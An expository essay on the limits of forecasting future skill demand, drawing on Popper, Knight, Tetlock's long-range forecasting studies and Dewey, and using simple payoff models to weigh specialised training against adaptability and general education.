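Next year's supply of engineers is nearly fixed, because almost all of them have already trained. A shortage is harder to forecast ten years ahead, because thousands of people will have a reason to end it. Higher pay and substitution can eliminate the shortage, or the cobweb cycle can turn it into a glut, as students drawn by high pay graduate years later into a market that no longer needs them all.

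Better estimates of how strongly people respond to pay would reduce this error. But forecasters would still have to guess what governments will do about visas, university places and public spending, and governments also respond to the forecasts.

Forecasters must also put every future worker into a category that exists today. If new job titles keep appearing at their average rate since 1940, then in ten years about 11 percent of workers will have a title that the census doesn't list today, and in forty years about 37 percent will. A forecast for a broad group can still be right, since a data scientist counts as a professional under any classification scheme, but the table of skills attached to that group will describe the work as it is today.

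Statisticians could shorten the delay between the first data scientists and the first official count of them by revising their lists of occupations more often, but they cannot list a kind of work that nobody has thought of.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody could ever remove this last limit. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the belief, which he associated above all with Marxism, that people can discover laws of history and use them to foretell the future. The main argument has three steps:

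1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper defended the second step by arguing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example that someone in 1957 who clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work would already have made much of the discovery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also thought he could prove this logically, because no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can work out its own future results in advance. On this view, a forecaster in 1957 could not have predicted how many web designers employers would want, because the job depended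 on knowledge that nobody had yet.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will learn later but don't know now, nobody can know it now. The article compares this to a professor telling a class that they won't know the answers to the exam questions they don't know the answers to. That is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The objection weakens Popper's claim to have settled the matter by logic. It matters less to someone planning a school curriculum, who can work from what is likely, and the article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably keep changing history.

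People can foresee an invention in outline. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. Herbert Simon and Geoffrey Hinton both described work that machines would eventually do, without having the finished design. They were much less successful at predicting when machines would do it. How long an invention takes depends on how hard the missing steps turn out to be, and nobody knows that until someone has taken them. Students need the date because a machine that arrives in 2030 calls for a different career than one that arrives in 2070.

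Popper accepted that some social prediction is possible, including conditional predictions by economists. These are safer to make than unconditional ones but harder to use, because whoever relies on them must still guess whether the condition will hold. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, gives the example of the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to large-scale war if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead. Poast considers the forecast "actually quite accurate", but it would be fairer to call it untested. Official job projections that assume full employment have the same drawback as other conditional predictions.

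### Eclipses, trends and ageing

Astronomers can predict an eclipse because they know the laws of motion and the present positions of the sun, moon and earth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought such unconditional predictions were possible over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive, and that human society is none of these. He also warned against confusing a trend with a law. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and someone who extends it without understanding those conditions cannot tell when it will stop. For example, clerical employment followed its trend only until businesses bought microcomputers.

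Forecasts of ageing are closer to astronomers' predictions than most social forecasts are. Everyone who will be 65 or older in 2066 had been born by the end of 2001. A statistician can count these people today and apply death rates by age, which usually change slowly. Migration, wars and epidemics can make the forecast wrong, but it depends less on future inventions than a forecast of the number of programmers does. Popper's argument therefore doesn't rule out forecasts of this kind.

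Poast calls forecasts of population growth over several decades "notoriously difficult". They have to include children who have not been born, and birth rates can change quickly. The number of 70-year-olds in 2066 is much easier to forecast than the number of 10-year-olds.

Even a perfect forecast of ageing is only the first step towards a forecast of skills. An older population will probably need more care, but how many nurses work in it depends on pay, public budgets, family life and what machines can do by then. In the 1980s, for instance, the number of young Americans fell, but the number of college teachers did not.

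### Knight's risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight made a different distinction, between ignorance that people can measure and ignorance that they can't. He used "risk" for cases in which people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to belong to any such group.

Knight described three ways of arriving at a probability. Anyone can calculate that a fair die has a one in six chance of landing on six. An insurer can't calculate the chance of a house fire that way, but can estimate it by counting how many similar houses burned down in the past. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory may have no comparable cases to count, and then has to rely on judgement. In practice the three overlap, since no case is completely unique.

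Retirement is a risk in Knight's sense. Nobody can say which nurses will retire next year, but records show roughly what share of 62-year-old nurses retire each year. This makes it easier to forecast how many nurses a country will need to replace than how many new posts it will need to fill. The effect of a machine that can do most office work is much closer to what Knight called uncertainty. Forecasters could compare it with the effects of electricity and the personal computer, but such cases are few and very different from one another.

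Knight's distinction also separates errors that forecasters can describe from those they can't. A range around a job projection, based on past errors, would account for the kinds of surprises that have happened before, but not for unprecedented ones, which have more time to occur the further ahead a forecast reaches.

People can also reduce risk by pooling it. A government that funds hundreds of courses can expect some of its errors to cancel out, but a student usually trains for one career at a time. Knight observed that for someone facing a single case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. Even if a college knew that exactly 80 percent of its graduates would find work in their field, a student still wouldn't know whether they would be among them.

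### Can experts see 25 years ahead?

Knight thought that even one-off judgements become somewhat more regular when grouped by the person who made them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has tested forecasters this way since the 1980s. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions reaching up to 25 years ahead.

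Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some of them specialists in the topic and the rest highly educated generalists. For each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, they gave the probability that it would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible changes of national borders, including secessions. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly and seldom. They scored each answer with a formula known as the Brier score:

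*error* = (*probability* − *outcome*)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The table compares the forecasters with two simple rules. One is to always predict no change. The other is to give every case a probability of change equal to the share of cases that did change, which nobody could have known beforehand.

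| Average error | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| No-change rule | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| True-frequency rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders:** specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| No-change rule | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| True-frequency rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

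At 25 years, specialists and generalists both beat the two rules on each subject, but specialists did better than generalists only on nuclear weapons. On average, specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71 to 75 percent chance of becoming declared nuclear powers within 25 years, while generalists gave them 51 to 54 percent. All three became declared nuclear powers in that time. When specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for generalists.

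In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, the same team measured how well the forecasters told the two kinds of case apart. Given one country that went nuclear and one that didn't, specialists rated the first as more likely to do so about 98 percent of the time at five years and 97 percent at 25 years. For borders, the figure fell from 86 percent to 75 percent for both specialists and generalists. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the experts beat chance on both subjects at every horizon.

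The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that some subjects are easier to predict than others because their causes are more regular. A country needs a few identifiable things to build a nuclear bomb, including the technology, the money and leaders who think it worth the sanctions. Borders change for all sorts of local reasons. By this reasoning, demand for primary teachers should be fairly predictable, because it depends mostly on the number of children, class sizes and the education budget. Demand for specialists in a new technology should be harder to predict, because it has far more causes and many of them haven't happened yet. Treisman also pointed out that some things are easier to predict over the long run than the short run, such as the effect of economic development on democracy.

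Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their results prove little. The forecasters were few, and they spent about a minute on each country. Only three countries account for all the nuclear changes. The team had picked fairly easy questions, and the period was a calm one. The specialists would have looked less impressive if Iran had built a bomb and its neighbours had raced to do the same. The results refute the claim that nobody can ever forecast 25 years ahead, but they don't show that labour economists can do it.

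Two of the findings could still improve skill forecasts. Averaging many people's answers made them more accurate, and helped most at 25 years. The other finding concerns how small risks add up. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in *T* periods is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 20 percent chance every five years becomes 36 percent over ten years and 67 percent over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10 percent or more did not raise their later answers enough. Students could make the same mistake about automation. If a machine has a 10 percent chance every five years of taking over an occupation's main task, the danger looks small at graduation, but the chance over a 45-year career is 61 percent.

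### Why the evidence is so thin

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review for the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found very little good evidence on forecasts reaching ten years or more. Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate they had to be. Even when a forecast is precise, the statistics needed to check it may no longer exist. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were or had much to gain from being right. Usually there was no simple rule to compare their forecasts with, and no way to tell which method had made the difference. Muehlhauser also doubted how far results from one kind of forecast apply to another.

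Scoring can also go wrong. A 1978 forecast was that 55.2 percent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990, and the actual figure was 58.5 percent. Most people would call that close. A study that Open Philanthropy commissioned marked it as a failure because the study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, and the share had already reached 55 percent in 1985.

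By these standards, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' checks on its own projections are some of the best long-range evidence available. But the bureau doesn't attach probabilities to its projections, so nobody can tell whether it was more confident about the ones that came true.

In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' forecasts were already poor at one to two years and only slightly worse further ahead. They captured roughly 16 percent of the variation in outcomes at one to two years and 13 percent at longer horizons, mostly three to five years. Open Philanthropy also uses these results to correct the common belief that expert forecasts are fairly good for a few years and then collapse.

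### How far ahead to trust each kind of forecast

Nobody has tested every kind of skill forecast at every horizon, so any grading is partly a matter of judgement. The horizons below are rough estimates for a forecaster with good data.

| What the forecast is about | How far to trust it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Basic skills used in nearly every job, such as reading | Several decades | It doesn't depend on which occupations grow |
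| The number of older people | 20 to 40 years | They are already alive |
| The direction of change in broad groups of occupations | 10 years, perhaps 20 | Trends are often long, and new jobs mostly fall into old groups |
| The size of a large occupation with few, regular causes, such as primary teaching | About 10 years | Forecasters can count the children or patients, though not future budgets |
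| New graduates entering a field | The length of the course | Most of them have already enrolled |
| Which of two middling occupations will grow faster | Very little, even at 10 years | The differences are smaller than the usual errors |
| Demand for a particular software tool | About a year | Fashions and products change quickly |
| A shortage or surplus | A few years, and only if it is large | Small errors on each side can reverse it |
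| The date when machines will take over a task | No dependable horizon | It depends on discoveries nobody has made |

The first row has the longest horizon but the least direct evidence, since it relies on such skills having stayed useful in the past. That record is weaker evidence now than it would have been in 2016, because it comes from a time before machines could read and write well.

A short course in a software tool can be finished well within the year or so for which forecasts about that tool are reliable. A hospital consultant's training can last longer than most of the horizons in the table. A medical student could learn from the longer forecasts that there will be many more old people to treat, but couldn't use them to choose between cardiology and radiology.

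## If the future is unknowable, should adaptability come before present needs?

Nobody can reliably tell a child who starts school in 2026 which occupations will need workers in the 2060s. Many educators have concluded from this that schools should spend less time preparing children for particular kinds of work and more time making them adaptable.

### The argument since 1897

In *My pedagogic creed* (1897), Dewey wrote that democracy and modern industry had made it "impossible to foretell definitely just what civilization will be" in twenty years. He argued that teachers therefore could not prepare a child for "any precise set of conditions" and should instead give the child "command of himself", meaning full use of eye, ear and hand, and the judgement to cope with whatever conditions came.

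By 1917, Ford was building cars on a moving assembly line and the United States had entered a world war. No teacher in 1897 could have planned lessons around either. But farming was still one of the country's largest occupations, as anyone might have guessed. Dewey had claimed only that nobody could foretell the future "definitely", which is much easier to defend than the claim that nobody can know anything about it.

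Dewey would also have disliked the idea of putting the future before the present. In the same essay he called education "a process of living and not a preparation for future living", and complained that schools justified their lessons by benefits in the remote future. "Present needs" can mean what employers want now or what matters in a child's life now. Dewey thought schools should serve the child's present life. His modern followers mostly argue against serving employers' current needs, which is the sense that matters for skill forecasts.

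In *Natural Development and Social Efficiency as Aims*, a chapter of his 1916 book *Democracy and Education*, Dewey also argued on economic grounds that training for too specific a job "defeats its own purpose" because inventions were abruptly changing industry. When methods changed, narrowly trained workers would find it harder to readjust than people with less definite training.

Benjamin (1939) satirized the problem in *The saber-tooth curriculum*, a story about a Stone Age tribe. Its first teacher, New-Fist, picks three subjects that he thinks his people need to stay alive: catching fish by hand, clubbing small horses and scaring sabre-toothed tigers with fire. Children who learn them live better than those who don't. Then a glacier muddies the stream, the horses leave and the tigers die of pneumonia. A few hungry people invent nets, snares and bear pits, but the schools keep teaching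 the old subjects.

In the story, the old men who run the schools defend their lessons by appealing to general abilities. They say they teach fish-grabbing to develop "a generalized agility", not to catch fish. The radicals want lessons in making nets, which the tribe needs now. The story's support for adaptability is therefore less clear than it seems. Claims about general abilities are hard to check, so a school can use them to defend almost any subject.

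According to Time's *Saber-Tooth Curriculum*, the book delighted a convention of 10,000 school administrators and professors in Cleveland, although Benjamin admitted only to writing the foreword. Later in the book, progressives reform the curriculum by caging two elderly tigers and having the children wave torches in their faces, which makes the lessons more realistic but no more useful.

In *Informing our future*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) argues that schools should spend less time teaching information and more time teaching students to judge and combine it, because nobody has any idea what people will do for a living in 2050. He contrasts this with China in 1018, when parents could expect wars and plagues but knew that most people would still be farmers and weavers in 1050, so they taught their children to plant rice or weave silk.

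Harari also predicts that much of what children now learn will probably be irrelevant by 2050, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that if nobody has any idea what work people will do then. In the same book, he warns that children might spend years learning to write the programming language C++, only for AI to do it far better by 2050. That warning looks right so far, but it is a forecast about a particular skill, and he thought nobody could make such forecasts.

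Technologists now give the same advice. In September 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told an audience in Athens that the future was hard to predict even ten years ahead and that "huge change is coming". Gatopoulos (2025) reports in *Learning How to Learn* that Hassabis therefore thought the next generation's most important skill would be learning how to learn.

Governments have adopted a milder version, which adds adaptability to present needs without putting it first. In its *G20 Skills Strategy* (2010), the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, advised them to teach adaptable core skills, especially the capacity to learn, rather than plan training around detailed forecasts. It reasoned that the technical skills employers need may change before colleges can rewrite their courses. But the first of the ILO's three objectives was to match training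 to current demand. When the G20 countries included the strategy in their development plan that November, they called for skills "better matched to employer and market needs", according to *Questions and Answers on the G20 Training strategy*.

### The argument in steps

In its strong form, the argument runs:

1. People use what they learn at school for decades.
2. Nobody can know which skills employers will want that far ahead.
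3. Training for a particular occupation pays only if employers still want its skills.
4. Adaptability pays whichever skills employers want.
5. School time is limited, so more of one kind of teaching means less of the other.
6. Therefore schools should put adaptability ahead of the skills employers want now.

The sixth statement doesn't follow from the first five, because they leave out how much each kind of training pays. If training for a trade pays ten times as much as general training when it succeeds, a student might sensibly choose it without knowing the odds very well.

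### When is a trade worth the gamble?

Suppose specialised training pays 100 if employers want the skill and 40 if they don't, while general training pays 75 either way. If *p* is the chance of guessing right, the average payoff from specialising is:

*p* × 100 + (1 − *p*) × 40 = 40 + 60*p*

This equals 75 when *p* is 35/60, or about 58 percent. General training is better only if the chance of guessing right is lower than that. At even odds, specialising yields 70 on average, 5 less than general training.

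A fairly poor forecast can still reach a 58 percent chance of being right. In the earlier example of a small expected shortage of engineers, the forecasters had a 67 percent chance of being right. If the skill pays 100 in a shortage and 40 otherwise, specialising is then worth 80 on average. When the forecasters' margins of error doubled, their chance of being right fell to 59 percent and specialising lost nearly all of its advantage.

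Averages are more useful to a ministry that trains thousands of people than to a student who will have one career. Economists often account for this difference by assuming that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Under that assumption, the specialised course is the better choice for a student only if the chance of guessing right is above 69 percent. The argument for general training is therefore stronger as advice to a student than as national policy.

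So far, a wrong guess has been permanent. Now suppose that a student who guesses wrong can retrain at a cost of *c* and then receive the full 100. The average payoff from specialising first becomes:

*p* × 100 + (1 − *p*) × (100 − *c*) = 100 − (1 − *p*) × *c*

At even odds this is 100 − *c*/2, which is more than 75 whenever *c* is below 50. The table gives the limit for other odds:

| Chance of guessing right | Average payoff without retraining | Specialising first wins if retraining costs less than |
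|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 | 28 |
| 30% | 58 | 36 |
| 50% | 70 | 50 |
| 70% | 82 | Any amount |

These limits assume that the student knows which skill employers want by the time they retrain. If the second guess is no better than the first, retraining leads to an average of 70 instead of 100. In that case, at even odds, specialising first is better only if retraining costs less than 20.

The result depends heavily on *c*, the cost of retraining, and Dewey argued in 1916, in essence, that narrow training increases it. If *c* is 40, specialising first yields 80 on average at even odds. If narrow schooling raises *c* to 60, the average falls to 70, and general training is the better choice. Dewey gave a reason to expect this increase but no measurements.

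### Hard to predict, or unknowable?

The second step of the argument is false as stated, because some forecasts, such as those of ageing and the need for reading, can be trusted for decades. Present demand is also good evidence about the near future, since only about a tenth of American jobs moved to a different occupation between 2014 and 2024. For someone starting a two-year course, what employers want now is one of the best available guides to what they will want at graduation.

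A follower of Dewey can accept all of this, because the argument requires only that "any precise set of conditions" be unknowable. A school that relies on a forecast that hospitals will need more nurses still doesn't know which equipment to teach them to use. Forecasting errors also accumulate over time. If a tenth of jobs moved to different occupations every decade and none moved back, about a third would have moved after forty years. The objection refutes the claim that nobody knows anything about future skills, but it barely weakens the claim that nobody should pick a trade for a five-year-old.

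Detailed forecasts can also fail over much shorter periods. Richardson and Tan (2007), in *Forecasting future demands*, compared projections from MONASH, Australia's most sophisticated model of labour demand, with actual employment between 1995 and 2003. The model's projection for electrical tradespeople was almost exactly right for 2003 but 33,000 too high for 2001. It projected that the number of numerical clerks would rise by 80,000, but the number fell by 20,000. The model got the direction of change wrong for three of the five occupations they compared at the end of the period.

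Five occupations are too few to judge a whole model by. G. A. Meagher, whose published forecasts Richardson and Tan had used, wrote a reply that discussed whether their sample was representative and whether the figures were really MONASH forecasts. But the years they covered were free of recession, which should have made forecasting easier. Colleges most need to know whether forecasts this detailed are better than none, and Richardson and Tan found no proper answer.

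### Slow training and present bills

One objection to putting adaptability first is that some training is slow, as with Moura Castro's nuclear engineers. Training a school-leaver to be a surgeon will still take years, however quickly a population learns.

This objection applies more to a university or a health ministry than to a primary school. At age ten, future surgeons need the same reading and arithmetic as other children. These slow occupations also employ a small part of the workforce, so a government can plan for them separately without designing every child's education around them.

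The need to earn a living affects far more people. Suppose the payoffs in the example are yearly earnings over a 45-year career, and employers want the specialised skill at first but eventually stop. A specialist who never retrains comes out ahead if the skill stays in demand for a little over 26 years, or 58 percent of the career. But most people value money now more than money later. If each year's delay makes earnings worth about 3 percent less, the skill has to stay in demand for only 19 years.

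Retraining improves the specialist's position further. If each retraining takes two years without pay and restores earnings to 100, a specialist could retrain five times and still earn slightly more in total than the generalist, but would earn less after a sixth. This calculation overstates the advantage of specialising because it leaves out fees, lost experience and the possibility that learning gets harder with age.

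It also leaves out living expenses. A 50-year-old with a mortgage may be unable to go two years without wages, however well the retraining would pay. The need to earn now is therefore a reason to learn useful skills at the start of a career, but also a reason to support anything that makes later learning quick enough to fit around a job. People who have savings or can borrow can afford to specialise earlier, while a wrong guess about which skills will matter does the most financial harm to those who can't.

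### Is adaptability itself a forecast?

The claim that adaptability pays whichever skills employers want still predicts that demand will change, that the new work will go to people rather than machines, and that employers will pay more to people who learn quickly. In 2010 the ILO went further and said that automation was reducing demand for routine skills while demand was growing for creativity, problem-solving and communication. Language models can now do some of the work that uses all three.

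The example can include this risk. Let *q* be the chance that general training keeps its value and pays 75, and suppose it pays only 40 otherwise. Its average payoff is then 40 + 35*q*, and it wins only if:

*p* < 0.58 × *q*

If there is a one in five chance that general training loses its value, *q* is 0.8 and the limit falls from 58 percent to about 47 percent. Specialising is now slightly better at even odds.

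A defender can answer that adaptability needs a much weaker forecast than any trade does. Someone who trains as a web designer is betting on demand for web design, while someone who trains to learn quickly is betting only that employers will want people to do something new. That would be true if web design grew, and also if another occupation replaced it. A weaker forecast is true in more futures, so *q* should normally be higher than *p*.

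This is the best reply the argument's defenders have, and it is largely right. But a likelier forecast isn't necessarily worth more to the person who relies on it. In the example, general training yields 75 and a correct bet on a trade yields 100, so *q* must be well above *p* for general training to be the better choice.

If machines did almost everything, training in adaptability and training in a trade would both pay little, so that future gives no reason to prefer either. The case for adaptability would be weaker if machines took over most work that involves reading, writing and analysis while plumbers and nurses stayed in demand. This is a serious possibility, because machines have so far taken on office tasks sooner than skilled physical ones.

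Teachers who agree that children should learn to adapt still have to decide what to teach them. Burgess's *What should we be teaching in the age of Artificial Intelligence?* describes two opposite answers to Harari's question. Nick Gibb, a British government minister, drew on the American educator E. D. Hirsch to argue that schools should keep teaching core knowledge. The academic Gunther Kress wanted to "flip the curriculum" and reconsider both what schools teach and how. Uncertainty about 2050 doesn't favour either answer, because the two men disagree about how children learn rather than how much anyone can foresee.

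### Choosing without a reliable forecast

Students and governments can make reasonable choices without knowing what work will look like in forty years. Training doesn't have to stay useful for a whole career to be worth taking. It has to stay useful long enough to pay for itself:

*horizon needed* = *lead time* + *cost of training* / *yearly gain in pay*

A six-month course that costs $10,000, including lost wages, and raises pay by $5,000 a year pays for itself in two years. The student needs a forecast of only two and a half years, and can rely mainly on what employers want now. A four-year degree that costs $120,000 and raises pay by $20,000 a year takes six years after graduation to pay for itself, so the student needs a ten-year forecast. That is near the limit of what forecasters do well, and a degree that leads to several occupations would be safer.

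Brazil's national industrial training institution, SENAI, estimates which jobs employers will need over the next five years by tracking how quickly firms take up existing technologies, according to the *G20 Skills Strategy*. This is easier than predicting inventions. In the same document, the ILO recommends short courses on top of a solid general education, so that the first people can be trained sooner after a new need appears.

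Students can also delay specialising. Suppose a student takes a general course, waits until demand is clear, and then adds the wanted skill at a cost of *g*. The payoff is 100 − *g*, compared with 100 − (1 − *p*) × *c* for specialising first and retraining if necessary. Waiting is better when:

*g* < (1 − *p*) × *c*

If there is an even chance that a specialist will have to pay 40 to retrain, waiting is better as long as specialising late costs less than 20. American medical students can already wait, because they choose a specialty only towards the end of medical school. Someone who started in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, had about three years to see how the software performed before committing. But a student who specialises late also starts earning a specialist's pay late, and a 16-year-old about to leave school may have no later course to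 wait for.

A government or a large college can train people for several fields at once. Suppose employers will want one of two trades, each equally likely, and a college has 100 places. If it puts everyone in one trade, the average student receives 100 if employers want that trade and 40 if they don't. If it splits the places evenly, the average is certain to be 70. Splitting doesn't raise the expected average, and half the students still end up in the wrong trade. But the country is certain to have 50 people with the skill it needs, some of whom can teach others. This protection is weaker if the trades are alike, because a machine that replaces translators may also replace copywriters.

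Richardson and Tan recommended a mixture of these methods for Australia's vocational colleges. They advised planners to:

- keep projections broad, limit them to about five years and update them often;
- make no serious effort to forecast skills that people can learn quickly, and respond to demand when it appears;
- carry out separate, detailed studies of major skills that take a long time to learn and to start teaching.

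Their reasons go beyond the poor forecasts. Employment in the electrical trades rose by 25,000 between 2002 and 2003, far more than the number of people who qualified that year. Most of the extra workers must have been qualified already and working in other jobs, unemployed or out of the workforce. About a third of Australian tradespeople had no qualification beyond school. A college that tried to train one person for each new vacancy would overlook most of the people who could fill it.

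Richardson and Tan also wanted planners to count the workers who would leave each occupation. The total came to about a million people over five years, or 2.1 percent of the workforce a year. They cite a Dutch evaluation that found forecasts of these departures far more reliable than forecasts of growth. This gives a college a fairly safe reason to keep teaching a trade that isn't growing.

Parts of the advice are harder to follow. One suggestion was to use projections to tell growing skills from shrinking ones, although the model had got the direction wrong in three of the five cases. The plan for slow-to-learn skills relies on better studies, such as a survey of every employer in Australian aged care and 6,000 of the staff. Such a survey describes the present very well, but it can't show what a ten-year course will be worth by the time a student finishes it.

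Planners can borrow from work on "deep uncertainty". RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies the term to cases in which experts or the people affected don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely each outcome is, or how to value the outcomes. Skill demand in the 2050s meets all three conditions, because economists disagree about how AI affects hiring, there are no agreed odds for the possible outcomes, and parents and employers want different things from schools.

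*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, a method for planning when the future can't be predicted. Analysts run a computer model many times under different assumptions, find the conditions in which a plan fails, and revise the plan. According to *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, a review of such methods, the aim is a satisfactory result in as many scenarios as possible rather than the best result in the most likely one.

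A small version for a student might look like this. The payoffs are invented, and the third course teaches a trade on top of a broad general education, which makes it longer and more expensive:

| What happens | Narrow trade | General course | Trade with a general base |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trade stays in demand | 100 | 75 | 90 |
| The trade fades | 40 | 75 | 65 |
| The trade stays, but machines do much general office work | 100 | 45 | 85 |
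| The trade fades and machines do much general office work | 40 | 45 | 50 |

If the student needs at least 60 to live on, the narrow trade and the general course each provide enough in two of the four futures. The mixed course provides enough in three, although it is the best choice only in the last row, where every option falls below 60. A student sure of the future in the first row should choose the narrow trade. A student who has no idea which future will happen has a good reason to choose the mixed course, even without assigning probabilities.

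The method still requires people to guess which futures to include and what each course would yield in them. Leaving out the last two rows would make the general course look perfectly safe, and the mixed course wins here only because its general part lowers the payoff just slightly when the trade does well. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) gives water, energy and coastal planning as examples of where the institute uses the method. Engineers in those fields can at least calculate what a sea wall does at each flood height. Schools would need an equivalent figure for how much easier a general education makes it to learn a new job.

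## Can adaptability be taught, and does it pay better than training for today's jobs?

The argument for adaptability depends on how much more cheaply a broadly educated person can learn a new job, and nobody has measured that directly. To do so, researchers would have to give similar people different kinds of schooling, wait for demand to change, and compare what each group spent on retraining. Instead, they have relied on indirect evidence, such as how quickly farmers take up new methods, whether chess lessons improve children's arithmetic, and which men still have jobs at 60.

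### What counts as adaptability?

Psychologists often measure adaptability by asking people to rate themselves. The Career Adapt-Abilities Scale, which Mark Savickas and Erik Porfeli published in 2012, has 24 items covering concern for the future, control, curiosity and confidence. But someone who has never had to change occupation can only guess how well they would manage, and a school could raise its pupils' scores just by making them feel more confident.

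Economists look at what people do when conditions change. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, proposed that education speeds up the adoption of new technology. In their model, the best technology anyone knows about, *T*, improves at a constant rate λ. The technology people actually use, *A*, catches up at a speed that depends on the gap between the two and on people's education, *h*:

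*growth rate of A* = φ(*h*) × (*T* − *A*) / *A*

The function φ rises with education. In the long run *A* and *T* grow at the same rate, so the gap settles at:

(*T* − *A*) / *A* = λ / φ(*h*)

Suppose the best technology improves by 2 percent a year and φ is 0.1. The best technology will then be 20 percent ahead of what people use. If more schooling doubles φ, the gap shrinks to 10 percent, and the technology in use is about 9 percent better than it would have been. The same schooling makes the technology in use about 17 percent better if the best technology improves by 4 percent a year, and has no effect on it if the best technology doesn't improve.

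The model gives a reason to provide more education in a fast-changing economy, but not to favor any particular kind. It treats education as a single quantity, so a year of welding could raise φ as much as a year of algebra.

Schultz (1974), in *Value of the ability to deal with disequilibria*, applied the idea to any economic change that makes people's existing arrangements unprofitable. On this view, education helps people notice the change, work out what it means for them, and shift their time and money accordingly.

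Much of the early evidence came from farming, where people decide for themselves what to buy and plant. In 1974 the economist Wallace Huffman found that maize growers in the American Midwest adjusted their use of nitrogen fertiliser faster where they had more schooling, but the better-schooled farmers may also have been richer or more able to begin with. Farmers can also order more fertiliser without anyone's agreement, whereas a redundant clerk has to persuade an employer to take on a beginner.

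### Does learning one thing help with another?

Schools can teach adaptability as a separate skill only if practice in one subject helps people with quite different ones, which psychologists call far transfer. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002) that researchers had disagreed about far transfer for a century partly because they meant different things by "far". They proposed nine dimensions to describe the distance. Three concern what the person learned, such as whether it was a fixed procedure or a general principle. The other six concern how much the situation has changed, including the subject, the place, the purpose and the time that has passed.

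A pupil who learns percentages in mathematics and uses them in physics the next day has transferred the skill only a short distance. Using percentages twenty years later to question a pension adviser is a much longer transfer on almost every dimension. Adapting over a career requires this longer kind of transfer, and experiments rarely last long enough to test for it.

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed experiments on chess, music and memory training in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017). People improved at what they practised and at similar tasks. Their gains in mathematics, reading or general reasoning were small, and almost vanished when the comparison group had also taken up a new activity. Much of the apparent benefit therefore probably came from novelty and raised expectations.

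Research on chess masters suggests why. William Chase and Herbert Simon showed in 1973 that masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. The masters have learned many chess patterns rather than improved their memory in general. These experiments count against claims like that of the elders in Benjamin's story, who taught fish-grabbing to develop general agility.

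Years of ordinary schooling do seem to have broader effects. In a 2018 review, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year raises intelligence test scores by one to five points. This may reflect long practice more than far transfer, since pupils spend thousands of hours on reading, arithmetic and reasoning, and the tests draw on all three. A higher score at 20 also does not show that someone will retrain faster at 50.

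### How specialised skills build on general ones

General education can help with later learning even if far transfer is rare, because specialised work uses general skills directly. For example, a programmer uses arithmetic to work out how long a calculation will take.

Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues (2023), in *Nested Skills in Labor Ecosystems*, mapped how skills depend on one another, using American data on what occupations required between 2005 and 2019. They sorted 120 skills, abilities and kinds of knowledge into 31 general ones, such as oral expression and critical thinking, 46 specific ones, such as programming and fine arts, and 43 in between. They inferred the dependencies from how often occupations need both skills in a pair.

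Suppose that, of 100 occupations, 60 need mathematics, 10 need programming and 9 need both. Then 90 percent of the occupations that need programming also need mathematics, but only 15 percent of those that need mathematics also need programming. Hosseinioun and colleagues would conclude that programming depends on mathematics.

The difference between those two percentages is weak evidence by itself. If the two skills were unrelated, about 60 percent of programming occupations would still need mathematics, because most occupations do, but only 10 percent of mathematical occupations would need programming. The better evidence is that 90 percent of programming occupations need mathematics, well above the 60 percent expected if the skills were unrelated. Hosseinioun and colleagues write that the two percentages are equal for unrelated skills, but that is true only if both skills are equally common.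 However, they also filter the links statistically.

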